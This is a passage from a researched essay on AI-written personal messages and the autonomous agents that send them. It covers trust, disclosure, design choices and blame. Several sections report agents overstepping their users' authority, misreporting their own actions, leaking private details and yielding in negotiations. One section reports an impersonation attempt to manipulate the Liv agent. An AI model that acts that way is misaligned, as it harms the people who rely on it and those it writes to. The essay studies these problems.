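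People may be most suspicious of kind messages. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports research in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. If people treat messages of unknown origin the same way, someone who writes a warm thank-you note is more likely to be wrongly suspected of using AI than someone who writes a rude message.

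Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, warn that people could also call a message AI-written, without evidence, just to discredit it. In a quarrel, a partner can avoid answering a complaint by saying "ChatGPT wrote that", and the person who wrote it has no easy way to prove otherwise. Earlier drafts would help, but few people keep drafts of text messages. Sahebi and colleagues add that the penalty for AI use may be especially unfair to people who need AI because of a language barrier or a disability.

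### Recipients want disclosure and then punish it

If senders said when they had used AI, recipients would have less need to guess. Sahebi and colleagues tested how people respond to such disclosure. Their 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. They then learned who had written it and rated how trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7.

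| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with help from AI | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

Afterwards, participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. They also predicted how their view of a text would change if its author disclosed help from AI, and their average answer was 4.17, where 4 meant no change. Sahebi and colleagues use the term "disclosure paradox" because people wanted disclosure and expected it to change their view little, yet readers of the labelled texts often rated JT lower.

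The paradox is weaker than the table suggests. The prediction was about AI that *helped* someone write. Such help barely hurt JT in the work email, so participants were about right there, but they were wrong about the social media post. Personal messages are probably more like the post than the email because readers expect them to be heartfelt, although an argument about remote work isn't very personal in either form.

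For a sender who has already used AI, the incentive to keep quiet is strong. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, admitting it would move the impression from 0.43 to −0.94, a drop of 1.37. Suppose discovery would cost *k* times as much as an admission, and *q* is the chance of discovery. Keeping quiet then has the higher expected cost only if

$$q > \frac{1}{k}$$

If being found out is twice as bad as admitting AI use, a sender who cares only about the recipient's opinion is better off not disclosing it unless the chance of discovery is above one half. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) list the chance of detection as a likely influence on this decision, along with the penalties and benefits writers expect and how often other people disclose.

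The risk of discovery accumulates over a long relationship. If each message has a 2% chance of being discovered, someone who sends a partner 50 AI-written messages has a 64% chance that at least one will be, and that discovery may make the partner doubt the other 49. Research on guilt suggests that many senders also care about honesty for its own sake.

Senders' beliefs about how much other people use AI may weaken that scruple. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, showed people in Britain and the United States examples of AI tools that alter text, voices or video. On average, the 765 Americans rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. Because the sample represented the US population, the two averages should have been similar if everyone had judged accurately. Either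 people overestimated others' use, as Purcell and colleagues conclude, or they understated their own.

The Americans also expected their own use of AI to match what they found acceptable more closely than other people's use would. For each extra point of acceptability they gave a tool, their own expected use rose by 0.78 points, but other people's rose by only 0.34. Someone who believes that everybody else uses AI irresponsibly may see little point in being the only one to disclose it, and Purcell and colleagues worry that such expectations could become self-fulfilling. But Setionago notes that the data come from 2021 and 2022, before many current tools were in wide use, and that "others" could mean anyone from a stranger to a relative.

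Zhu and Molnar concluded the opposite, that people underestimate how many others use AI for messages. They compared the participants' guess that 42% of Americans had done so with the 46% of participants who had. The comparison is weak because people who answer online surveys for money may use AI more than the general public. Whatever people believe about AI use in general, they don't seem to apply it to the email they are reading. The participants judged Alex as if there were no chance of AI use, even though they thought about four in ten Americans had used it for messages.

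Writers and readers also disagree about when AI use needs to be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people a description of someone using AI to write and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Some participants imagined being the reader and others the writer. In the baseline case, the writer gave the AI little guidance, made little effort, couldn't have produced the text alone, and copied little of the AI's wording. The odds of calling disclosure necessary in this case were 80% lower for participants who imagined being the writer than for those who imagined being the reader.

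The disagreement depended heavily on how much the writer guided the AI. In the study's statistical model, readers and writers almost agreed when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite goal and everything else stayed the same. Readers cared less about disclosure in that case, while writers cared slightly more. So the two sides differ most when a sender types "write something nice for her birthday" and sends the result. The recipient would most like to know about the AI in that situation, but the sender doesn't feel a matching duty to disclose it. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers give themselves too much credit for text they produced with AI.

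Surprisingly, the writer's effort had no detectable influence on either side. Recipients judge a sender partly by effort, but they may want to know whether the sender used AI even when the sender worked hard. The study covered texts such as job applications, tutorials and stories, so its results may not hold for letters between friends.

Even an honest disclosure can go unnoticed. In the experiment with JT, 22% of those who had just learned that AI wrote the text alone, and 18% of those who had learned that it helped, then gave the wrong answer about who wrote it. Most of them said a human had. When JT had written it alone, only 4% answered incorrectly. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment with a short text on nutrition, in which only about 42% of those who saw an AI label recalled any mention of a source.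 A sender who adds a small note about AI may therefore feel they have been honest, even though the recipient never noticed the note.

### Dating profiles and first messages

Online dating combines these problems. Two people who match on an app know each other only through a profile and a few messages, so the wording matters more than it would between friends. This gives many daters a motive to improve it with AI. The evidence on trust covers online dating directly, since Zhu and Molnar's second experiment and the work by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman both included dating profiles.

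Suppose Priya matches with Dan and Owen on a dating app, and both send her funny, attentive messages. Owen writes his own, but a chatbot writes Dan's. If Priya doesn't consider that either man might be using AI, she assumes both wrote their own messages and gives Dan the same credit that Owen earned, even though Dan did much less work.

Now suppose she has read that 30% of such messages are AI-written, and adjusts her opinion perfectly. With the figures from Alex's emails, the formula gives both men a score of about zero. Her judgment is now right on average but wrong about each man. Owen scores 0.39 lower than he would if she knew the truth, and Dan scores 0.94 higher. Better calibration has lowered Dan's score, but it has also lowered Owen's because of what other men do. Telling her that he writes his own messages may not help Owen, because Dan could say the same.

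The Airbnb results suggest that she may not doubt both men equally. She might suspect whichever one seems more polished, and that could easily be Owen. If Dan cares only about her opinion before they meet, his safest course is to say nothing.

That changes if they meet, because Dan then has to be funny over dinner without help. Priya may notice the difference even if she never guesses the cause. If she does, she has wasted an evening, and Dan has probably lost more than he would have by admitting early on that a chatbot helped with his opening line. Daters who only want to keep a match talking don't face this test, so the risk of discovery does the least to restrain them.

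Priya can protect herself without learning to spot AI text. She would learn more from a short phone call before dinner than from rereading the messages, particularly if she asks about something Dan wrote. If he said a film had made him cry, she could ask which scene. Such a question wouldn't hurt Owen, whereas an accusation of using ChatGPT might well end the conversation.

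## Agents that write and send messages on their own

Dan read the chatbot's jokes before he sent them to Priya. A *personal agent*, though, can work in its user's accounts without a new request for each task, so it may send messages in the user's name that the user never sees.

### From a standing instruction to a reply

Suppose Nadia keeps losing touch with her friends and sets up an agent to help.

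1. *Standing instruction.* In March, Nadia tells the agent to help her keep up with her friends.
2. *Access and memory.* She connects her texts and calendar, and the agent stores notes on what her friends write.
3. *Decision to write.* In May, her friend Joel texts that he starts a new job on Monday and is nervous. Nadia is busy and doesn't read it. On Monday morning, the agent matches the date in its notes to the instruction from March and starts a message.
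4. *Drafting.* The agent writes, "Good luck today! You'll be great. Drinks on Thursday to celebrate?" Her calendar shows nothing on Thursday.
5. *Approval.* Depending on her settings, Nadia either gets a request to approve the message or hears nothing.
6. *Sending.* The text reaches Joel from Nadia's number.
7. *Handling the reply.* Joel answers, "It means a lot that you remembered. I'm a wreck. Can I call you tonight?" The agent can answer him, wait, or alert Nadia.

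If Nadia had asked a chatbot for a good-luck text, she would have known about the job. With the agent, she made her last decision in March and never knew about the job that Joel thanks her for remembering. He has no reason to suspect this, since recipients who are told nothing about how a message was written generally assume that a person wrote it.

The arrangement is most likely to break down when Joel replies. If the agent answers "Of course, call any time!", it has committed her to talking to him that evening. If it alerts her instead, she has to catch up on a conversation that Joel thinks she started.

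The second step also affects Joel, because the agent's notes include what he told Nadia in confidence. OpenAI has released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and send texts on a Mac. Sataua (2026) pointed out that the person installing it has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations don't.

### What current agents can send, and when they ask

Meta's agent Muse can send emails, book travel and negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dinner party for which Muse suggests a menu and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Users choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. Muse asks the user before taking "sensitive actions", which Meta says include sending an email.

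A separate program, Sentinel, checks what Muse proposes to do and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time, and lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without another request.

OpenAI launched Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents", in September 2026. In December, it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). When the user is away, a dot looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with tools that can't change anything (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

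OpenAI's dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) says that users also define what a dot may do on its own and can add "Custom Rules", and that a separate check takes place before it acts.

The Mac plugin comes closest to Nadia's case because it works with ordinary text messages. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's suggested prompts has ChatGPT check the user's calendar and reply to someone with free times for dinner. By default, ChatGPT sends a text only after the user approves the wording and the recipients. But the user can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat", and ChatGPT then stops asking for approval in that conversation. OpenAI warns users about this setting,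 according to iClarified (2026).

By default, then, these companies' agents ask before sending a personal email or text. A message usually goes out without the user reading it only if the user has granted standing permission, approved the message without looking, or built an agent with looser rules.

People may often approve an agent's actions without checking them. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start doing so reflexively. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

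Suppose Nadia's agent drafts 40 messages a month and gets two of them wrong. If she reads all 40 carefully and catches 80% of errors, an average of 0.4 bad messages a month go out. If she taps "approve" by reflex and catches only 10%, 1.8 go out, hardly better than the two that would go out with no approvals. Suppose instead that the agent asks her only about the ten riskiest messages, which contain one of the two errors, and she reads those carefully. Then an average of 1.2 go out, so asking her about fewer messages can prevent more errors than asking about all of them if she would approve those by reflex.

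That result depends on the agent picking the right ten. A filter can easily recognise a purchase as risky, but the risk in a personal message often depends on facts about the recipient. "Happy Father's Day!" looks harmless, but it can hurt a friend whose father has just died or who has just had a miscarriage.

### Liv and the group chats

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) is the fullest account of an agent among friends. In February 2026, Leonardo Borges built an agent called Liv using Anthropic's Claude, and then added it to his friends' group chats. The paper describes two months of its use in nine groups on WhatsApp and Signal, with about 15 to 20 people. It draws on chat records and written interviews with 12 of the friends.

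Liv had its own name, picture and phone number, and access to Borges's calendar, email and a credit card. It organised lunches for the group, including the venues, bookings and guest lists. Borges told his friends that it had done this "completely independently". Liv replied, "you gave me a credit card and Gmail access, the rest was natural consequence". Another time, Borges told it to agree on a venue with the group and let him know once it was done, and it completed the booking without his review.

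Borges and Gill argue that a friend who read a message from Liv couldn't tell from the chat whether Borges had asked for it, Liv was following a standing instruction, or Liv had acted with no instruction at all. Borges could therefore use the excuse "Oh, that was Liv, not me". The paper offers this line as an illustration and doesn't describe an occasion when Borges used it.

The distinction matters to the friends because if Borges asked for a particular restaurant, the choice reflects his taste and perhaps some thought about theirs, but if Liv chose it unprompted, it may reflect neither. Borges and Gill propose that agents keep a record of how each action came about and let the people affected read it.

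Messages from Liv at least arrived under Liv's name. When an agent texts from its user's own account, there is a fourth possibility, that the user typed the message, and recipients will normally assume this is what happened.

Liv's handling of replies caused trouble too. One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react to it. She had agreed to Liv's presence in the group, but nobody had told her that a system belonging to one member could store what she posted. Another friend asked Liv what day it was on Borges's birthday, and Liv answered "Valentine's Day".

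The study has serious limits, most of them stated in the paper. Borges built the agent, took part in the chats, analysed the records alone, and sells a subscription service based on Liv. Everyone interviewed was a friend of his, and the study leaves out people who declined to join a group with Liv in it. The study also had no comparison group, so the friends' reactions may be due in large part to novelty or to their fondness for Borges.

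The claim that friends couldn't tell the three cases apart is also inferred from how the messages looked, and nobody asked the friends to guess. A researcher could ask them where each message came from and compare their answers with the agent's logs. Friends who knew Borges well might do better than chance, since some restaurant suggestions are obviously his.

### Failures that users may not notice

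An agent can finish a task in a way its user wouldn't have wanted. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this a *delegation failure*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described at least one such failure. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, including exceeding the authority the user granted and misrepresenting what the agent did. In Nadia's case, the agent might offer Joel her spare room, or tell her it had congratulated him when it hadn't.

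The researchers then asked 73 experienced users about specific failures. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If this holds for messages, users who are asked to report problems will mostly report minor ones.

These were participants' opinions about how noticeable the failures were, and didn't test whether people noticed them. Participants may also have rated some failures as severe because those failures were hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did, but this is partly circular because people could only report failures they had noticed.

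The Reddit posts came mainly from people who use agents for programming, and people tend to post about dramatic problems, so we can't tell from the study how often agents mishandle personal messages. Programmers can also notice an agent's mistakes more easily than Nadia can, because faulty code often produces an error, whereas Joel may simply decide that she has become a bit glib and say nothing.

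Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result as successful. Nadia might regret letting an agent send an apology that ended a quarrel but included an admission she had wanted to make to Joel herself.

### Representing one person to another

Nadia's agent has a harder job when Joel wants something she doesn't, because it has to decide what to reveal and when to give way. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that leading models may disclose the user's private information unprompted and routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance. They attribute this to training that rewards openness, agreeableness and reaching agreement, which suit an assistant talking to its own user but can harm that user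 when the assistant talks to someone else.

Liv shared a small personal detail without being asked. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, it told the group that Borges's day looked open and that the "only thing on the books is a family call at 11pm", though the friend needed only a yes or a no. Liv consistently refused when friends openly asked for gossip about Borges, so the leak seems to have come from helpfulness, and a rule against sharing secrets might not have caught it.

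Hua and colleagues tested models in six simulated settings, including haggling over a price, negotiating a job offer and arranging a meeting. They also trained a small model to bargain better. When it was the buyer, 3% of its opening offers were below its target price before training, and 78% were afterwards. A single version of the small model averaged a score of 0.627 for its side across the six settings, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Training can therefore change a model's tendency to give way too easily. The large models in the comparison are older than GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at their launch, so current agents may behave differently.

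A better negotiator isn't necessarily a better representative among friends. Suppose Joel wants to move the drinks to Friday, Nadia's only free evening that week. Agreeing would cost her 3 points of enjoyment and give him 5. If she values each point of Joel's enjoyment at *w* points of her own, she should agree when

$$5w > 3$$

or when *w* is above 0.6. An agent that counts only her side sets *w* at zero and refuses, while one that always gives way says yes even for people she barely likes. To represent her faithfully, the agent would need to know how much she cares about Joel, and this week's answer may differ from last week's.

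### Who answers for the message

In a 2020 experiment on blame, Hohenstein and Jung varied whether a text conversation went well or badly and whether the messaging app offered smart replies. When the conversation went badly, participants put some of the blame on the AI and less on their partner. When it went well, they didn't think the AI had much influence on the outcome.

Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In their experiment the roles were reversed, and the AI took blame that would otherwise have gone to the person.

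An agent that sends messages by itself gives its user a more believable excuse than a smart reply, which goes out only when the user taps it. Nobody has tested whether the agent also takes more of the blame. If Nadia's agent sends Joel something tactless and she tells him "that was my agent," he may not think her tactless, but he also learns that she let software handle their friendship.

There is a good case for holding Nadia answerable anyway. She chose the agent, gave it access and decided whether it had to ask, and she benefits from the time it saves. Joel had no say in this. Accepting the excuse would also give her less reason to check her settings. And if she disowns the tactless text, she can't fairly accept his thanks for the good-luck one. One of Borges's friends already applied that logic to praise, answering "Liv" when asked whether Borges or Liv deserved credit for a good analysis.

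The main objection is that Nadia may have done nothing careless. If she told the agent never to discuss money and it asked Joel about a loan anyway, the company that made the agent deserves much of the blame. But someone can be answerable for harm without being to blame for it. If a dog slips a sound lead and knocks someone over, its owner may not be at fault, but still owes that person an apology and help getting up. Nadia similarly owes Joel an explanation and a correction, because the agent can't mend the friendship for her.

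In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a bereaved passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote. The ruling concerned a company and its customer, but the reasoning that people can rely on what someone's chosen system tells them applies at least as well to a text an AI agent sends from a friend's number.

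The person giving an agent orders may not be its owner, either. One member of Borges's groups posed as him and tried several tricks to get Liv to act on false authority. Liv detected the attempt by checking the message's metadata. If Liv had missed it, the group would have seen the result as an ordinary message from Liv, and Borges would have had a much stronger case that it wasn't his doing.

### When both people use agents

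Documented exchanges between friends' agents are rare and minor. One of Borges's friends built an agent called Balthazar, which met Liv in a shared group. One agent wrote a joke about a "robot uprising" and the other replied "no promises". When a person addressed both at once, part of the response was that agreement between AIs trained on similar data "means nothing". People watched the whole exchange, and nothing depended on its outcome. The negotiations Hua and colleagues studied had more at stake but were simulated.

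Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) predict in *Avatar Intelligence* that people's agents will handle much of their users' routine scheduling, negotiation and exchange of information with each other. In one example, two agents look for a meeting time that suits both users and consult them if there is none. The prediction is plausible because a meeting time and place are just as useful whoever arranged them.

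Wu and colleagues propose scoring agents by *U* − *λP*, where *U* is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, *P* is the work of overseeing it, and *λ* is the weight given to that work. This score makes sense for an agent that books a table. But if an agent sends all of Nadia's birthday messages without her, *P* falls to zero and the score rises, even though her involvement was much of what her friends valued. The score would reflect that loss only if *U* fell, and Nadia may not know about the loss.

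Agents that are too agreeable could also commit two people to something neither wants. Suppose Nadia and Joel would both rather stay in on Thursday. Her agent proposes drinks, his accepts because refusing seems unfriendly, and each goes out to avoid disappointing the other. People do this without AI too, but on the phone they might hear each other's reluctance.

An apology would work less well this way. If Nadia's agent apologises for a missed dinner and Joel's agent replies "No worries at all!", their messages make the quarrel look finished. But Nadia herself hasn't apologised and Joel hasn't forgiven her, and he may still be angry when they next meet. There is no known documented case of two friends' agents settling a quarrel like this.

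## Design choices that raise or lower delegation

Nadia's app could have shown her Joel's text and asked what she wanted to tell him. The language model that wrote to him without her was already good enough for that. Designers decide how long a suggestion is, when it appears and what the user must do to accept it, and these decisions affect how much of a message people leave to the AI.

### Size of the suggestion

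Someone who gets help one sentence at a time still has to plan the message, while a full draft already includes a plan. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 Americans with an interest in politics play staff in a legislator's office and answer three emails from constituents. A third wrote alone, a third could type "@" to see five suggestions for a sentence, and the rest could press a button that put a complete draft into the editor. GPT-3 wrote all the suggestions and drafts, and 1,000 other people later rated replies for helpfulness.

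| | No suggestions | Sentence suggestions | Full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three emails | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Average length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |
| Share of the text that participants wrote | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Average helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given full drafts mostly edited rather than wrote, adding roughly 21 words of their own to each reply, compared with about 45 for people given sentence suggestions. They left 26% of the drafts unedited and discarded only two out of 120. People with sentence suggestions felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves, but they were less satisfied with the help and saved no significant time.

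A constituent mainly wants a clear answer, so the helpfulness ratings may not apply to messages to a friend who wants to know that the sender cares. Even for letters to constituents, people who would happily use full drafts themselves were less comfortable with their legislators using them.

Shorter suggestions don't fully protect people's sense of authorship. Zhang and colleagues' editor offered one sentence at a time, and only on request, yet people still felt less ownership than when they wrote alone. Combining short and long suggestions isn't a sure solution either. In the mobile email study, people who used the combined design missed more key points than those who typed.

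### Help that waits for the sender's own words

An assistant can also wait until the sender has written something and then offer to improve it. Ashish Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested an early system of this kind in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*. (Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of Claude conversations, is a different researcher.) The team recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a site where people support each other through mental health problems. They gave all the volunteers brief training in empathy, then had each one answer ten real posts.

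For 139 of them, a prompt above the text box read, "Would you like some help with your response?" If they clicked it, the system suggested new sentences to insert or replacements for existing ones, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!" The volunteer could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups. They judged the reply written with AI available more empathic in 47% of comparisons, the unassisted reply in 37%, and the two equal in the rest. On a computer measure of empathy from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with AI available and 1.48 without. The gain was larger among people who said they found such replies hard to write (1.74 against 1.25) than among the others (1.79 against 1.60).

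When help is optional, some people who could benefit from it will not use it. Of the 116 volunteers whose habits the researchers could classify, 22% never asked for help, and their replies scored lowest for empathy. However, they may just have been less interested in the task.

Only three of the 116 people asked for help on every post and always used it, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not over-rely on the AI. But the researchers didn't deliberately include bad suggestions, so the study can't show whether people accepted text they should have rejected. One volunteer complained that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". Anyone who accepted such a suggestion without having had that experience would have told a stranger in distress something false. The people who wrote the posts also never received the replies, so the study measured only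 how empathic the replies looked to others.

### Timing, and questions instead of wording

An assistant that asks questions leaves the sender to find the words. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with suggested wording in an experiment with 401 people. Half wrote a letter of gratitude to someone they knew, and the others wrote a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes with help from Ami, an assistant that ran on GPT-4o.

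In each group, about half the participants got *co-writing*. When they paused for about a second, Ami showed a continuation in faded text, which they could accept with the Tab key. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." The other participants got *scaffolding*. When they hadn't typed for 20 seconds, or whenever they requested one, Ami asked a question, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, but added nothing to the text.

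The researchers measured participants' feelings before and after writing, and their views of the tool and the text afterwards. Several effect sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. A value of 0.02, or about 2%, is small.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings | Rose more with co-writing (p = 0.037) |
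| Positive minus negative feelings, from −24 to 24 | Rose by 0.83 to 1.55 points with co-writing; changed by −0.46 to 0 with scaffolding |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | Higher with co-writing (0.023); the gap was 7 points among people writing reflections |
| Ownership, on a slider between "me" and "AI" | More "me" with scaffolding (0.020); the gap was 22 points among people writing reflections |
| Ownership, on a separate questionnaire | No significant difference (0.002) |
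| Control, on a slider and a questionnaire | No significant difference (0.007 and 0.003) |

People liked co-writing better and felt slightly better after it, but they credited themselves with more of the text when they used scaffolding. The ownership result is shaky because it appeared on only one of two measures, and the gap was not significant among people writing letters, the task closest to a personal message. The result for positive feelings is also fragile because the researchers ran dozens of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

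The experiment had no group that wrote without AI. Writing about gratitude tends to lift people's mood anyway, so the study can't show that either kind of help contributed to the improvement. The two kinds of help differed in timing as well as content, so a question after one second might have annoyed people as much as the suggested wording did, and a suggested sentence after 20 seconds might have left them feeling more like authors.

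Among people who could co-write with the AI, those who accepted a larger share of suggestions felt less ownership (a correlation of −0.43 on the slider) and less control (−0.24). This doesn't prove that accepting suggestions weakened those feelings, because someone who cared little about the letter from the start might both accept more text and feel less attached to the result. People who accepted more suggestions also rated the experience more highly, so a company that judges its product by acceptance rates or user ratings could miss that these users feel less ownership and control.

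The comments help explain these results. Twelve percent of people with scaffolding said it made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those with co-writing. People with co-writing more often complained that it interrupted their train of thought (13% compared with 6%) or covered their own text. But one person with scaffolding said that when they stopped to read a question, the system treated this as another pause and asked another question, so the interruptions would "snowball".

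An AI can also get facts it lacks by asking the user questions. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a system that asks workers about an incoming email and writes the reply from their answers. This made replying more efficient and had mixed effects on how close users felt to the people they were writing to. It addresses the main weakness of the system in the mobile email study, whose drafts often missed the point when users gave the AI no input. The AI still chooses the wording, so the sender has to check it.

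### Number of options

More options raise the chance that one will fit, but people have to read them all. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people with sentence suggestions spent nearly four of their 16 minutes choosing. They each opened about 20 menus of five options, so they spent around 12 seconds on each menu. Some complained that the options were too alike, and one noted that most began with "I agree!"

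Some people who had received a single full draft wanted two or three to choose from. Three drafts of a breakup text would help if one were brief, one explained the reasons and one proposed meeting to talk, but three similar drafts would mostly add reading. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choice, because the suggestions differed in length as well as number.

### Effort needed to accept

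A designer could add a step that users must complete before accepting a draft. When Tao and colleagues required students to justify each decision in writing, the students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions without accepting fewer sound ones.

Making people decide on each suggestion separately may not be enough to keep them from accepting everything. Of the students who only had to click "accept" or "reject" for each of eight suggestions, 31% accepted all of them, compared with 32% of those who could accept all eight at once. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, but the difference between 31% and 16% could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

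Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes when they had to write reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were thin, such as "it's reasonable", and some students gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Someone who had to justify each sentence when texting a friend would probably start giving "sounds good" as the reason within a day, or switch to another app.

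### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can follow a recommendation. Doctors and pilots use checklists for this purpose. In Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

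When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given a forcing function. The three kinds of forcing function did not differ significantly. People given one picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion right away. People with no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so forcing functions undid only part of the harm from bad advice. They also didn't improve overall results when the meals where the AI was right were included.

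Participants found the forcing functions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These designs also mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, so using them could widen the gap between those people and everyone else.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on writing. Their 214 participants did work-related tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more tiring, and doing both may have been worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' preferences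 to choose the most effective step.

No known experiment has tested cognitive forcing on personal messages. The gratitude study comes closest, but it didn't require people to think before they saw the AI's text and didn't measure over-reliance. A researcher could give people a briefing, as in the mobile email study, and, before showing them the AI's draft, have half of them write one line about what they wanted to say. If writing the line helped, fewer replies from that half would miss the point.

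### Personalization

An assistant that has learned from a sender's old messages can increase delegation while making people less aware of it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants used more AI text yet felt more ownership. Personalization may also remove wording that sounds unlike the sender and would have prompted them to slow down and check.

In the same study, presenting the assistant as a coach called "Emma" did not prevent the loss of ownership. Personalization also needs samples of the sender's writing, and messages to a partner or friend can contain that person's secrets as well as the sender's.

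### Labels for recipients and for senders

An app could tell recipients that AI helped with a message. Fu and colleagues tested a line stating that an AI communication tool had generated "elements" of a reply. With the line, the helpfulness rating fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for replies edited from full drafts, which could be due to chance, and from 0.62 to 0.56 for unedited GPT-3 replies. The paper gives a p-value of 0.07 for the second drop, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. Both drops are small compared with those for John's apology, probably because readers judged whether a reply was useful rather than whether its sender cared.

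Wang and Luppi argue that AI remains a tool when it fixes spelling but becomes a third party to the relationship when it interprets the partner and proposes what to say. A label could mark only the second kind of help, so that a corrected typo isn't treated the same as a love letter written by a chatbot. However, an app can't always tell which kind it has given.

Apps could also encourage disclosure without requiring it. Fang and colleagues propose tools that help writers describe their AI use, and nudges that highlight the facts writers see as reasons to disclose. For example, an app might tell writers before they send a message that 80% of the wording came from AI. An easy way to credit the AI may also help, since many more people named it as the author of a postcard when they had a menu than when they had a blank field.

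None of these studies measured whether a label changes how much people delegate. A sender who expects a penalty might write more of the message alone, or might copy the chatbot's text into an app that adds no label.

Labels that only the sender sees avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues built an editor that showed suggestions in grey, but accepted text turned black like the rest, so writers could no longer see which words were their own. One of Fu's participants wanted AI text and their own text kept distinct. Welzel and Vincent built an interface that shows writers, as they work, how closely their text matches the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four students tried it.

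### "Write my breakup text"

Suppose Ravi has been seeing Elena for two years and types "write my breakup text" into a chatbot. It could respond in several ways.

The chatbot could write a full script: "I've thought about this a lot, and I don't think we're right for each other. You mean so much to me, and I hope we can stay friends." Ravi gets it in seconds and only has to copy it. But he never told the chatbot why he was leaving, and he doesn't want to stay friends. Wang and Luppi point out that choosing words for a partner involves predicting how they will take them. Here the chatbot has made that prediction without any information about Elena.

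The chatbot could instead first ask two questions, such as "Have you decided, or are you still thinking about it?" and "What do you most want her to understand?" Chatbots already do something similar when people seek emotional support. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), the AI asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of 75 conversations. If Ravi says he has decided, and that he wants children but she doesn't, the draft can give his real reason. If he hasn't decided, he needs a different kind of help than a draft.

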